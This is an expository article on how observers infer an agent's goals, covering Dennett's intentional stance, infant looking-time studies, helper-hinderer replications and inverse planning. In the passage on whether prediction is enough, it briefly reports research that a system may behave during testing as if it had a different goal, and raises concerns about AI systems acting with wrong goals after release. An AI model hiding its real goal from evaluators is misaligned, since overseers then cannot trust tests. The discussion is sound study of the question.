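# Inferring an agent's goal from its actions, with common knowledge of purposes and the line between intended and foreseen effects

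## What it means to attribute a goal to an agent

To attribute a goal to an agent is to explain its actions by what it is trying to bring about. The agent can be a person, an animal or a machine, and the observer is whoever watches and works out what the action is for. People attribute goals to one another all day, mostly without noticing. Psychologists, philosophers, lawyers and computer scientists have each studied part of this process.

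Someone in a kitchen pours water from a bottle into a cup. In *'Obsessed with goals'*, the developmental psychologists Csibra and Gergely (2007) list goals the person might have: to fill the cup, empty the bottle, cool or warm the cup, measure out some water, store it, play with something wet, or get a drink. Most observers would immediately assume the person wants a drink, although the arm, bottle and stream of water could look the same in every case. Observers choose between these goals using what they know about people, kitchens and cups, nearly all of which they learned before the pouring began.

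### Goals, means and side effects

A goal is a state of affairs that an agent acts to bring about, and a means is whatever the agent does or produces to reach it. One goal can be a means to another. A full cup is the goal of pouring and also a means to a drink, so "What is she doing that for?" can have more than one right answer.

Pouring a cold drink from a bottle also makes the bottle lighter, chills the cup and makes a noise. An intended effect is one that the agent acts to bring about, as an end or as a means to one. A foreseen side effect is one that the agent expects but does not act to bring about. A thirsty person knows that pouring will leave the bottle emptier but doesn't pour for that reason, so the emptier bottle is a side effect. If someone makes the same movement with the same expectations, but to clear out bottles for recycling, the emptier bottle is a goal.

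Efficiency alone won't always separate an action's goal from its side effects. Hammering, for example, is an equally good way to drive in a nail and to make sparks. Csibra and Gergely point out that it helps to know the person is building a wooden house, since a driven nail contributes to a house and sparks do not. The distinction can matter a good deal in ethics. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* describes the principle that it is sometimes permissible to cause a harm as a foreseen side effect of doing good, even where causing the same harm as a means would be wrong.

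### Reasoning from actions to goals and back

An observer who sees a friend fill a kettle may infer from this action that the friend's goal is to make coffee. The observer then infers further actions from that goal, expecting the friend to get a cup, heat the water and add a spoonful of grounds. In practice, people make both kinds of inference together. If the friend reaches for the tea bags, the observer concludes that the friend is making tea instead, or suspects that the friend is mistaken about what is in the box.

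Csibra and Gergely class both as inverse problems, in which the available information isn't enough to determine a single solution. For example, there are countless ways to get coffee, including planting a coffee bush in the garden. Vision is also an inverse problem, because infinitely many arrangements of objects could produce the same flat image on the retina. The visual system handles this partly by assuming that light comes from above, which is nearly always true outdoors but can be false when the light comes from a lamp on the floor.

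For goals, the corresponding premise is the rationality assumption, which says that the agent picks roughly efficient means to its goal, given its beliefs and circumstances. It rules out, or at least counts against, goals that the action would serve badly, but it doesn't require the agent to be clever or the goal to be sensible. Experiments with moving shapes suggest that infants rely on something like it in their first year or so.

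### The intentional stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett built an account of minds on the assumption that agents act rationally. *Intentional Systems* (Dennett, 1971) describes three ways a player might predict the moves of a chess computer. The player could trace the electricity through the machine, which Dennett calls the physical stance, or read the program and assume that it runs as designed, which he calls the design stance. By 1971, the best chess machines were too complex for even their own designers to predict from the design stance. The player's best hope was the intentional stance, which means crediting the machine with goals and with information about the board, then working out what the most rational move would be.

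We can predict what an agent will do by treating it as rational. We first work out which beliefs it ought to have, given where it is and what it has been exposed to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) defines believing something as, roughly, taking it to be the case. We then work out which desires the agent ought to have, and predict that it will do whatever furthers those desires in light of its beliefs. If a mouse can see a cat at one hole and cheese at another, we don't need any training in animal psychology to predict that it will go toward the cheese.

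Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, goes much further and concludes that if the intentional strategy reliably predicts much of a system's behaviour, the system really does have beliefs and desires, and there is no further fact to look for.

This seems to let in even a lectern, which stays where it is, as one would predict of a rational agent whose only desire was to remain at the centre of the civilised world. Dennett replies that the attribution yields no prediction the observer didn't already have, since everyone knew the lectern would do nothing and picked its "desires" to match. The philosopher Bennett, in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, adds a related requirement that he calls the unity condition. An animal seeks food in many different ways, in response to many different sights and smells, and a physiologist would probably find nothing that those episodes share and other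 behaviour lacks, so only the goal unites them. A thermostat seems to fall short of that standard, because one simple mechanism already explains everything it does.

Dennett's best argument that the pattern is real is a prediction contest between a human and a Martian who can calculate the path of every particle. Both overhear a telephone call in which Mrs. Gardner learns that her husband will be home within the hour with his boss and will pick up some wine. The human predicts that a car will soon stop in the drive and two people will get out, one carrying a bottle. The Martian can make the same prediction only by computing every junction and near collision on the way. If it never sees why the human needed so little information, it has missed a real pattern in the world.

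### Whether prediction is enough

On one view, saying that a system has a goal only means that the intentional stance predicts it well. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah raised the main worry about this view in a comment on jbkjr's essay *Grokking the Intentional Stance* (2021). People who fear advanced AI expect a system to do something new and disastrous after its release, and they often explain this by saying it will have the wrong goal. But the evidence that the stance predicts the system well comes from situations in which no disaster occurred, and it is unclear why the predictions should hold in a situation unlike any of them. Shah thought that an argument about new behaviour needed something more, such as facts about the system's mechanism or the tendencies that its training favours.

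A second commenter, Chris Leong, asked directly about what is inside the agent. A magnet can move a metal ball around so that the ball seems to be pursuing something. The stance may fit the ball's path well, but most people would deny that the ball on its own is an agent, because they expect an agent to contain goals and some way of modelling what would happen if it acted differently. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) raises the same doubt about AI systems, whose outputs may not reflect any stable inner state that plays the role of a belief.

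The defence is that better predictions are still the only test, as long as the observer requires enough of them. If the magnet is removed, the ball stops "wanting" anything, so the attribution to the ball fails on the next trial. jbkjr answered Shah along these lines, arguing that an observer can also require the attribution to predict behaviour in unfamiliar conditions. To build such an attribution, the observer will want it to mirror the real causes of the behaviour, and will need assumptions about how the system works inside. Those assumptions explain why the attribution still works in unfamiliar conditions, but they don't change what it means to be an agent. Shah agreed with this reply.

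Prediction seems to be the right test of a goal attribution, but an observer who has only a record of past behaviour can't tell whether an attribution would predict what the agent does in a new situation. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, describe how a system with one goal may behave during a test as if it had another, because doing so is useful to it. Both attributions then fit everything the observer has seen. Examining the system's internals is one way to find out which attribution will keep predicting its behaviour.

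How well an attribution predicts an agent's other behavior is partly an empirical question, and Smolin and Wilder (2026) tested it for beliefs in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*. They asked a range of language models 16 questions about each of 500 cases in three domains. The tasks were screening patients for kidney disease, spotting the hidden enemy in the party game Werewolf, and forecasting the results of social science experiments. Some questions asked for a probability and others for a decision. From some of the answers they inferred a single number per case, the model's supposed degree of belief, and used it to predict the rest. For the most capable models, the predictions ranked cases correctly 80 to 95% of the time. They also explained roughly 60 to 80% of the variation in the answers when both the domain and the way of posing the decision (a probability threshold, a penalty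 for each kind of error, a bet) were new. Weaker models were much less predictable.

So an attribution can generalize beyond the data that suggested it. But these beliefs were about yes-or-no questions, and using a bet instead of a threshold is a milder kind of novelty than Shah had in mind.

Some philosophers doubt that there is anything objective to test. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, examine a definition on which a mouse has the goal of getting cheese to the extent that "it is optimising for cheese" predicts its moves. In a maze with no cheese, random wandering fits that hypothesis as well as any other behaviour. It is also unclear whether the goal is this piece of cheese, any cheese, or an end to hunger. They conclude that a measure of goal-directedness reflects only how well a formal model fits the system it describes. Dennett could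 accept most of this. He holds that we are free to choose whether to adopt the intentional stance, but that how well it works once adopted is an objective fact. The remaining disagreement is over whether that counts as a fact about the mouse.

### Policies and reward functions

Computer scientists need something more exact than "goal", so they use policies and reward functions. A policy is a rule that specifies what an agent does in each situation. For the person in the kitchen, part of the policy might be to keep pouring while the water is below the brim and otherwise stop. If a policy involves chance, it gives a probability for each possible action. A policy does not include the agent's purposes. A reward function represents what the agent is trying to achieve by giving states or actions a numerical score, such as 10 points for having had a drink and minus 1 for every trip across the room.

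An observer who knows an agent's reward function and has a description of the kitchen can calculate the policy that scores best. If someone then moves the cups from the left-hand cupboard to another one, a policy of reaching into the left-hand cupboard fails, but the observer can use the same reward function to calculate a new policy. This is the practical reason to infer an agent's goal and not just record its habits, though the inferred goal only helps if the observer has the reward function right.

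Arghal and colleagues had a language model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, steer through small grids to a goal square, and compared its policy with the best possible one. In one version they added a key that opened nothing. The model still reached the goal in 98.9% of runs, but it picked up the key in 17% of them, and three quarters of its suboptimal moves went towards the key. On grids with two equally short routes, one of which ran through a useless key, it collected the key 67.3% of the time. A reward function that scores only the goal square predicts most of this behaviour but not the detours. Adding a small reward for keys could explain them, but so could a habit left over from text in which keys usually open doors, and the moves alone don't show which explanation is right.

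### Weighing one goal against another

Bayes' rule is the standard way to calculate how far a piece of evidence should shift an opinion. Applied to goals, it runs:

P(goal | action) = P(action | goal) × P(goal) / P(action)

The probability that an agent has a particular goal, given its action, is how likely the goal seemed beforehand multiplied by how likely the action would be if that were the goal, rescaled so that the probabilities of all the candidate goals add up to 1.

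Say the person with the bottle is tidying up after a party and standing next to the sink. Before she acts, the observer thinks there is a 70% chance she wants to empty the bottle and a 30% chance she wants a drink. She takes a cup and pours the water into it. Someone who wanted a drink would use a cup nine times out of ten and otherwise drink from the bottle. Someone who wanted to empty the bottle would nearly always use the sink, and use a cup one time in ten.

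| Goal | Before | Chance of using a cup | Product | After |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Get a drink | 0.30 | 0.9 | 0.27 | 0.79 |
| Empty the bottle | 0.70 | 0.1 | 0.07 | 0.21 |

The products add up to 0.34, and dividing each by that sum gives the last column. Seeing the cup was enough to reverse the observer's opinion. If the observer had also considered that she might be measuring water for a recipe, the cup would have been about as likely under that goal as under getting a drink, so seeing it would not have helped tell those two goals apart.

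The figures 0.9 and 0.1 come from the rationality assumption. Using a cup is a sensible way to get a drink but a roundabout way to empty a bottle beside a sink. Without such an assumption, any action could fit any goal, and the middle column would be guesswork. The figures are not 1 and 0 because people are sometimes careless or odd. Computer models of goal inference account for this with a formula instead of a rough estimate.

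What an action shows about an agent's goal also depends on what the agent believes. If someone pours a bottle into a cup because she thinks the sink is blocked, she may only be emptying the bottle, so the pouring is little evidence that she wants a drink. Dennett accepts that an observer has to attribute beliefs and desires together for this reason. He also notes that when a prediction fails, people first suppose that the agent hadn't heard or seen something, or cared more about something else, and only much later doubt its rationality. This habit is usually a good one, but taken too far it lets an observer fit any behaviour to any goal by attributing strange enough beliefs, as in Dennett's example of a lectern that stays still because it wants to be at the centre of the civilized world and believes it is already there.

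Three questions remain. When an agent's behaviour fits several goals, which one does it have? Which of the effects it expected did it intend? And what changes when agents' purposes are common knowledge in the game-theoretic sense, meaning that each agent knows the others' purposes, knows that the others know this, and so on?

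## How people read goals from movement

For their 1944 paper *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior*, the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed students a short silent film. In it, a large triangle, a small triangle and a disc move around a rectangle, part of which opens and shuts like a door. Heider and Simmel asked 34 of the students to write down what happened. All but one described living things acting on purpose, such as the large triangle chasing the disc or the disc trying to get out of the house.

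The shapes have no faces or limbs, so the students could rely only on movement, layout and what they already knew about chasing and hiding. The film shows how readily people attribute goals, but not how they do it. Csibra and Gergely compare three mechanisms that could explain it: remembering what similar actions led to, imagining oneself in the agent's place, and working out which end would justify the action in the circumstances. A movement alone is rarely enough to identify the goal, so each mechanism needs an added assumption and goes wrong when that assumption is false.

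### Remembering what the action usually leads to

An observer who relies on association needs to have seen the action before. When they see someone loading a coffee machine, they recall what has usually followed, a cup of coffee, and take that to be the goal. Association also works in reverse, so an observer who knows that someone wants coffee thinks of the usual way of making it. In both cases, the observer assumes that people act for the same ends as last time, and by the same means. This is often right because much of everyday life is routine, and it is fast because the observer doesn't have to consider alternatives.

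Association doesn't help an observer interpret a new action. It also ignores circumstances. If the water supply is off, an observer who relies on association will still expect the person making coffee to go to the tap rather than use the bottle of mineral water on the table.

The worst problem is that most actions have several regular effects. Csibra and Gergely's example is someone running towards a bus stop round the corner. Running makes people sweat, and it sometimes gets them onto buses. The observer's memory links running to both effects but doesn't mark either as the goal. If anything, the observer should take sweating to be the goal, since it follows nearly every run.

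Even so, association may be enough to explain a well-known result with infants. Amanda Woodward (1998) had 6- and 9-month-olds watch a person reach repeatedly for one of two toys, for example a bear on the left and never the ball on the right. Then the toys changed places, and the person reached either to the old place, where the ball now was, or to the new place, where the bear was. Infants tend to look longer at events that strike them as new or unexpected. These infants looked longer when the person reached for the ball, even though the arm movement was the one they had seen before. They had picked up which toy the reach was for.

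Infants don't read a goal into every movement that ends at a toy. In a follow-up, Woodward (1999) let the back of a hand drop onto the toy, and 5- and 9-month-olds formed no expectation about which toy the hand would touch next. There is also some doubt about what longer looking measures. *Actions Seen through Babies' Eyes* replicates the basic result, with 19 of 24 infants looking longer at the new goal, but reports that looking time did not match predictive gaze, meaning where infants look before the agent gets there. So an infant may notice afterwards that a goal has changed without having used the goal to predict the agent's movement.

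### Imagining oneself in the agent's place

According to simulation theory, the observer uses her own decision-making as a model of someone else's. To predict an action, she starts from the agent's goal, works out what she would do to reach it, and expects the agent to do that, without doing it herself. To infer a goal, she imagines having one desire after another until she finds one that would have led her to do what she just saw. This assumes that the agent is like her, with a similar body and similar preferences. The theory gained support from the discovery of mirror neurons, brain cells in monkeys that respond in much the same way when the monkey performs an action and when it watches one.

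Simulation accounts for circumstances much better than association does. An observer who imagines wanting coffee with the water off will soon think of using the mineral water. But simulation fails for agents unlike the observer, for actions she has never performed, and for goals she has never had. Heider and Simmel's triangles are also hard to explain by simulation, because a viewer can imagine being the small triangle only after she has decided that it is the sort of thing that wants something.

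If infants understood other people's reaching through their own, they shouldn't understand it until they could reach. At first, the evidence fitted this prediction. Three-month-olds, who can't yet reach for and grasp things, looked equally long at both kinds of reach in Woodward's set-up. Sommerville, Woodward and Needham (2005) then gave three-month-olds "sticky mittens" covered in Velcro, which let them pick up toys by swiping at them. After some practice, the infants responded as older ones do.

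Woo, Liu and Spelke (2023), in *Infants rationally infer the goals of other people's reaches*, suspected that the problem was instead an ambiguity in Woodward's set-up, where the person reaches for the same toy in the same place, so either could be the goal. Older infants have probably learned that people usually reach for an object because of what it is. Three-month-olds might see that a reach has a purpose but not know whether the goal is the toy or the place.

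They tested this in five experiments with 117 three-month-olds. That total counts 21 infants twice because they took part in both of the last two experiments. In every experiment, the toys changed colour and a bell rang when the hand touched one, because earlier work had found that infants this young make sense of a reach only if it visibly causes something. The table shows the average time infants looked when the hand then went to a different object or to a different place.

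| What the infants first saw | Different object (seconds) | Different place (seconds) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reaches for one object in one place | 22.0 | 22.0 |
| Reaches for one object in two places | 13.2 | 9.5 |
| Reaches for two objects in one place | 7.3 | 13.2 |
| The same, but the person then moves to a new seat | 9.3 | 15.0 |
| A hand drops onto one object in two places | 11.4 | 11.6 |

The infants formed no expectation when the evidence was ambiguous. When the person kept reaching for one object wherever it was, they expected him to reach for that object again, and when he kept reaching to one spot whatever was there, they expected him to reach to that spot. They needed at most 14 reaches to learn this. The new seat changed the path of the arm, so the infants had not simply learned a movement. In the last experiment, the hand fell passively onto the toys while the person looked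 away. This set off the same colours and bell, but the infants formed no expectation about the hand.

In that last comparison, the actor's gaze, the control of the arm and the part of the hand that touched the toy all changed together, so we can't tell which of them the infants responded to. The first experiment took place in a laboratory and the rest over video calls, which probably explains the longer looking times in the first row. The infants' opposite responses in the second and third rows don't depend on a comparison with the first.

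So infants don't need experience of reaching to treat a reach as having a goal. The mittens may have worked by teaching them that touching a toy makes it move. Woo and colleagues also raise a more basic problem for the idea that infants understand other people's goals by starting from their own. If a baby has only sensations of light, sound and movement, it is unclear how it would learn what its own goals are. None of this rules out simulation in people who already have the skills it requires.

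### Working out what would justify the action

Csibra and Gergely favour teleological reasoning, in which the observer assumes that the agent is acting rationally and looks for an outcome that the action would achieve efficiently, given the circumstances, including any obstacles. Observers can use the same reasoning to predict an action from a goal and the circumstances. They can also infer a missing circumstance when the action doesn't fit the goal under the known circumstances. For example, one-year-olds who see an apparently pointless detour will infer a hidden obstacle.

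A wish to sweat doesn't explain why the runner is heading for the bus stop, or why she sped up when the bus appeared, since running on the spot would produce just as much sweat. A wish to catch the bus explains both. If no bus is due for an hour and she has running shoes on, exercise becomes the better explanation.

Gergely, Nádasdy and colleagues (1995) tested whether 12-month-olds reason like this. Infants watched an animation in which a small circle repeatedly jumped over a barrier to reach a large one. The experimenters then removed the barrier. Infants looked longer when the small circle made its familiar jump, which now served no purpose, than when it went straight across, which they had never seen it do. Other infants, who had first watched the circle jump with no barrier in its way, showed no such difference. An observer relying on association would have expected the jump again. The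 result is also hard to explain by simulation, since one-year-olds have never jumped over anything and a circle's body is unlike theirs.

Efficiency also helps a learner decide which parts of an action to copy. A friend making coffee may hum a tune or smile at the smell of the beans, but these don't help make the coffee. Gergely, Bekkering and Király (2002) had 14-month-olds watch an adult switch on a light by touching it with her forehead. Some infants saw her do this with her hands free, and others saw her do it while holding a blanket around herself with both hands. A week later, 69% of the infants who had seen her with free hands touched the light with their heads, compared with 21% of those who had seen her holding the blanket. When she was holding the blanket, she used her head because her hands were busy, so infants with free hands had no reason to do the same. When her hands were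 free, she presumably had some other reason, so using the head might matter.

Observers can also use teleological reasoning to discover goals they have never come across. Csibra and Gergely imagine a friend who pours your coffee into a second cup, washes the first in cold water, pours the coffee back, washes the second, and keeps going. This seems pointless until you notice that the coffee has cooled enough to drink without being diluted. They think only humans learn new goals by watching in this way. Other animals can check an action's result against a short list of goals (food, shelter, a mate), but people do many things that are useful only as steps towards something much later.

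This kind of reasoning requires the observer to know a lot. A detour round a glass wall looks pointless to someone who hasn't noticed the glass, and someone who doesn't know how a machine works can't tell which button presses matter. The agent also has to be reasonably efficient. The reasoning is slow too, which is one reason Csibra and Gergely think people use all three mechanisms together. The observer immediately guesses a goal by association, checks it by simulation or reasoning, and stores whatever they learn by reasoning as an association for next time.

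### Reasoning or perception

Teleological reasoning is a form of inference to the best explanation, in which anything the observer knows might matter. If Bob wants a biscuit and there is a tin of them beside him, we expect him to open the tin. If we learn that the tin is locked, we stop expecting this, and if we then learn that it has a large hole in the back, our expectation changes again. In *Goal Ascription for the A-rational*, Clarke argues that people identify some goals too fast to be reasoning this way. Clarke uses the philosopher Jerry Fodor's contrast between general reasoning, which can draw on any belief, and "input systems" such as those for vision and speech. Input systems are quick, we can't introspect on how they work, and our beliefs have little effect on them.

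Reddy and colleagues (2013) found that three-month-olds about to be picked up adjust their posture, for example by stiffening their legs or raising their arms, within roughly a tenth of a second of the adult starting to approach. Recognising a single speech sound, one of the fastest things the mind does, takes 125 to 167 milliseconds by one estimate. Experienced tennis players respond to the direction of a serve within 127 milliseconds of the start of the movement. If it takes about that long just to see what is happening, there is no time left to reason about it.

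Clarke's other argument is about awareness. People can tell from the speed of a wrist or the opening of a grip whether someone is about to eat an object, throw it or give it away. When experimenters question them straight afterwards, they seem not to know that they used such cues, although people can usually report the beliefs behind their deliberate reasoning when asked.

Clarke is rightly cautious about all this. Some people may have guessed before the information was available, and nobody had formally tested whether people could become aware of the cues if they tried. A quick response to a movement also isn't necessarily a response to its goal. An experienced tennis player could have learned that a certain turn of the racket sends the ball left, without thinking about what the server is trying to do.

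But a defender of reasoning who says this concedes that quick, learned links explain part of how people read goals, which is what Csibra and Gergely say about association. Clarke disputes the claim that reasoning is needed for every goal, which Clarke finds in Csibra and Gergely's earlier papers. Their 2007 comparison makes a weaker claim. It is still disputed whether anything in the fast process is sensitive to efficiency, or whether the process relies entirely on cues such as grip and direction. The experiment in which infants watched a jumping circle can't settle this, because looking times last many seconds and leave plenty of time for slower thought.

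### The trouble with helpers and hinderers

Some of the most famous infant studies tested whether babies judge agents as well as understand them. In 2007 Hamlin, Wynn and Bloom showed 6- and 10-month-olds a character that tried and failed to climb a hill. A helper pushed it up, and a hinderer pushed it down. When the infants could choose between the two, 26 of 28 reached for the helper. The usual interpretation is that these infants understood that the climber wanted to get to the top, saw one push as help and the other as hindrance, and reached for the helper because they liked it better.

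Scarf and colleagues objected in *Social Evaluation or Simple Association?* (2012) that the climber also bounced at the top of the hill, and that infants might just like whichever character they associated with the bouncing. Hamlin (2015), in *The case for social evaluation in preverbal infants*, tested bouncing against a social cue and concluded that infants' preference for the helper depended on whether the climber gazed towards its goal. Other laboratories later had trouble finding the preference at all. Schlingloff, Csibra and Tatone (2020), in *Do 15-month-old infants prefer helpers?*, used animations from Hamlin's group and followed Hamlin's advice on procedure, but only 16 of their 32 infants chose the helper.

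*Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers* (Lucca, Yuen and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest test. Thirty-seven laboratories on five continents tested 1,018 infants aged 5.5 to 10.5 months on the hill scenario and included 567 in the analysis. The helper was the choice of 49.34% of infants who saw a climber, while 55.85% of those who saw the same pushes applied to a lifeless object chose the character that pushed it up. Neither figure differed reliably from chance or from the other.

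Margoni and Tan (2026) have since pooled 181 results from 4,036 infants in *Infants' Social Evaluations Revisited*, covering several types of kind and unkind behaviour, and estimated that 64% of infants prefer the kinder agent. They found no sign of publication bias, but larger studies reported smaller effects, and results differed between live shows and films. Infants may have a real preference that the hill scenario does not bring out well. Woo, Tsang and Hamlin (2026), in *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers*, found that 22 of 24 infants looked longer at a puppet that returned a dropped ball than at one that ran off with it. They suggest that looking is a less noisy measure than a single reach, and that babies tested soon after the pandemic lockdowns may have been wary of strangers. These explanations are possible, but they were proposed after the 37-laboratory replication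 failed. For the hill scenario, that replication should count for far more than the original result from 28 infants.

The replication is evidence against a preference for helpers. An infant could fail to choose the helper either because it didn't understand the climber's goal or because it understood the goal but didn't care who helped, and the choice alone can't distinguish these. The case that infants attribute goals rests on the reaching and detour experiments, which don't depend on infants liking one character more than another. Those experiments also mostly used small groups, so the exact size of their effects deserves some of the same caution.

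Infants can also tell helpers from hinderers without preferring either. In *Examining the Robustness of Neural Correlates of Infants' Sociomoral Evaluations*, Soleimani, Tan and colleagues recorded electrical activity from the scalps of 6- and 12-month-olds as they looked at pictures of a puppet that had helped open a box and one that had kept it shut. A response that researchers associate with social perception was stronger for the hinderer, while one associated with attention didn't differ. An earlier study using the hill scenario had found the social response stronger for the helper, so the response can't safely be taken as a sign of liking or disliking.

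The best remaining evidence that infants attribute goals comes from a helping scenario that doesn't ask them to choose between characters. Pepe, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *Infants use helping to infer the existence and strength of caring relationships*, showed 52 infants aged 14 to 15 months one character that helped another push a boulder uphill and one that pushed the climber and boulder back down. Then a wall stood between the climber and a platform it wanted to reach. Infants looked for 20.9 seconds on average when the former hinderer moved the wall, and 17.2 seconds when the former helper did. When a newcomer needed the help instead, a second group of infants looked equally long whether the helper or the hinderer moved the wall. Infants seem to have expected the helper to keep helping that particular character, without expecting it to be kind in general. Pushing a boulder and moving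 a wall look nothing alike, so infants probably needed some grasp of what the character was trying to do each time to connect the two.

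## Computing a goal by running a planner in reverse

If observers find goals by asking what would justify an action, we should be able to write that reasoning as a calculation and check its answers against people's. The best-known attempt, inverse planning, uses a planner, which is a program that takes a goal and a description of the surroundings and works out what to do. The observer starts with the actions and runs the planner on each possible goal to see which one would have made those actions likely.

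### From goals to actions and back

The observer starts with a list of candidate goals and a probability for each. For each goal, the planner calculates the total cost of every step the agent could take next, which is the cost of the step itself plus the cost of the lowest-cost route from there to the goal. In a maze, the cost might be distance.

If the observer assumed that agents always take the cheapest step, a single stray step would rule out the true goal for good. Most models therefore use the softmax rule, which makes worse steps less likely but never impossible:

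P(action | goal) = exp(−β × cost of the action) / Σ exp(−β × cost of each available action)

Here exp(x) means e to the power x, and Σ means adding up the terms for all the available actions. β (beta) measures how reliably the agent picks the lowest-cost action. Suppose an agent can take one of two steps, one leading to its goal at a total cost of 5 and the other at 6. If β is 0, the agent chooses at random. It takes the lower-cost step 62% of the time if β is 0.5, 88% if β is 2, and over 99% if β is 5.

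The observer then uses Bayes' rule to infer the goal from the actions, as in the example of the bottle and the cup. For a path of several steps, the observer multiplies the probabilities of the steps under each goal.

How much an observer learns from a step depends on β. Suppose that stepping left, compared with stepping right, makes the trip to goal X one unit shorter and the trip to goal Y one unit longer. Seeing the agent step left multiplies the odds of X against Y by e to the power β, which is about 1.6 if β is 0.5 and 7.4 if β is 2. An observer who assumes the agent is careful therefore learns more from each step, but makes worse mistakes if the agent is careless.

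### The route not taken

Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, tested this calculation on people. They showed 16 volunteers short films of a dot crossing a grid 17 squares wide and 9 high, and told them that each dot was an intelligent alien heading for one of three lettered goals. Goal A was in the top right corner, B in the bottom right, and C moved between trials. A wall ran up from the bottom edge, between the alien and the right-hand goals. When the film paused partway, the volunteers rated how likely each goal was.

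In some films the alien goes up and round the end of the wall. If the wall is solid, this is the shortest way to both A and B, so the route doesn't help us tell which one is the goal. In other films, the wall has a gap in the middle, and an alien heading for B could have gone straight through it.

The softmax rule quantifies this. Assume the choice of route is a single decision, and that going round is one unit shorter than going through the gap if the goal is A, and one unit longer if it is B. With β at 2, an alien heading for A goes round 88% of the time, and one heading for B does so 12% of the time. If A and B were equally likely at the start and C is ruled out, seeing the alien go round raises the probability of A from 50% to 88%. The same path would leave it at 50% if the wall were solid, because the alien would have had no gap to go through instead.

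The volunteers reasoned the same way. They rated B much less likely early on if the wall had a gap. When the alien was just past the wall and its latest steps still fitted A and B equally well, they rated A nearly twice as likely as B.

### How closely the model matches people

Baker and colleagues compared three versions of inverse planning. In the first, the agent has one fixed goal. In the second, the agent has a small probability of changing its goal after each step. In the third, the agent may have a subgoal, a place it wants to visit on the way. They also tested a heuristic based only on the agent's latest movement, in which the inferred goal is whatever the agent just moved towards.

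The table shows how well each model's probabilities correlated with people's average ratings, where 1 is a perfect correlation. In the first experiment, with 99 stimuli, people judged the alien's goal at the moment the film paused. In the second, another 16 people watched a longer path and judged what the alien's goal had been at an earlier point on it. In the third, 23 people watched an alien travel to a goal several times and predicted its route from a new starting place.

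| Version | Goal now | Goal earlier | Next route |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| Goal that can change | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Goal with a possible subgoal | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Latest movement only | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

The heuristic scored 0.96, only 0.01 below the full model, which takes far more computation. The gap is small partly because the alien took a fairly direct path in most of the films, so its latest step pointed the same way as all the earlier ones. The heuristic also still uses the planner to score that latest step. Baker and colleagues built the heuristic by taking the version of the model with changeable goals and setting the probability of a change to its maximum, so that the calculation ignores every step but the last.

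The trials with a gap in the wall separate the two at the tenth and eleventh steps. At the tenth step, the alien's recent movement fits A and B equally, so the heuristic rates them about the same, while people favour A because of the route the alien took. In some trials, the alien turns clearly towards B at the eleventh step, and people switch to B at once. The version with one fixed goal matches people at the tenth step but not at the eleventh, because all the earlier evidence against B still counts. Only the version with changeable goals matches them at both steps. These trials account for all of the heuristic's large errors, and they are much better evidence for inverse planning than the overall correlation.

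In the second experiment, people's answers changed from point to point along the path. Both versions that explain the whole path by a single final goal fit these answers poorly, because they predict the same answer at every point.

The third experiment dealt with the problem of inferring too many stops. If someone walks home from work by a slightly crooked route, an observer could explain the route perfectly by inventing a stop for every bend. Bayes' rule discourages this because a goal with an extra stop starts out less probable than a simple one, and becomes more probable only if it explains the path much better. Avoiding an obstacle is enough to explain a bend without an extra stop. A long detour for no visible reason is better evidence of a stop, and so is passing through the same spot from several different starting places. People's predictions followed this pattern closely.

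No single version matched people's answers best in every experiment. Baker and colleagues suggest that people also infer what kind of goal an agent has, and they found some support for this. In each experiment, the version that best matched people's answers also best explained the aliens' movements.

The experiments all used simple mazes. The researchers told the volunteers that they were watching an intelligent agent and, in the first two experiments, which goals it might have. Outside the laboratory, listing the possible goals may be the hardest part. The researchers also had no independent measure of β. They chose the values that best fitted people's answers, and these ranged from 0.5 to 5. The results don't show whether people apply a theory of how agents behave or imagine themselves in the agent's place, since either could involve running a planner in reverse.

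### Adding what the agent believes

The maze model assumes that the agent sees everything. Without that assumption, the observer considers pairs of a goal and a belief, and uses the planner to predict what an agent with each pair would do. In 2017, Baker, Jara-Ettinger, Saxe and Tenenbaum extended inverse planning this way with a model that infers desires, beliefs and perceptions together.

Suppose a woman walks past a nearby café, which is open, to reach one further away. Before she sets out, the observer thinks there is a 60% chance that she prefers the near café and a 10% chance that she believes it is closed. If she prefers the near one and knows it is open, she walks past it only 5% of the time. In every other case she walks past it 95% of the time. After seeing her go by, the observer should lower the chance that she prefers the near café to 18% and raise the chance that she believes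 it is closed to 20%. An observer who took for granted that she knew it was open would put the chance that she prefers the near café at only 7%.

Recovering false beliefs from real records of movement is likely to be hard, because the main sign that someone thinks a place is closed is that they don't go there. In *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories*, Doering, Malladi and colleagues (2026) simulated walkers who chose among 24 destinations and sometimes wrongly believed that a few were closed. They trained a neural network to infer the walkers' beliefs and preferences from their paths, giving it the true answers during training. It classified 76% of the beliefs correctly, but most of these were true beliefs that a place was open. For false beliefs alone, it scored 33 out of 100 on a measure that penalises both misses and false alarms. Removing the part of the network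 that inferred beliefs changed its accuracy at predicting destinations by less than one percentage point.

Doering and colleagues also ran a version of inverse planning that inferred destinations but not beliefs. Given a walker's whole path, it identified the right destination 93% of the time, compared with 56% for the network. Halfway along the path, the two were about equal, at 35% and 36%. Inverse planning had a large advantage in this test because its softmax rule closely matched how the simulated walkers moved, and nobody has such an exact rule for real pedestrians.

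### Helping, hindering and pushing things around

An agent's goal can also depend on someone else's. Ullman, Baker and colleagues, in *Help or Hinder*, proposed a simple way to represent this in 2009. An agent that wants to help or hinder another has the reward function

reward = ρ × (the other agent's expected reward) − (cost of its own action)

If ρ (rho) is positive, the agent is helping, and if ρ is negative, it is hindering. The size of ρ determines how much effort the agent will make. To calculate this reward, the first agent's planner has to include a plan for the second agent, and the observer then works backwards through both. The definition doesn't depend on any particular movement, since pushing someone along, clearing a boulder out of their way and stepping aside for them can all raise the other agent's expected reward.

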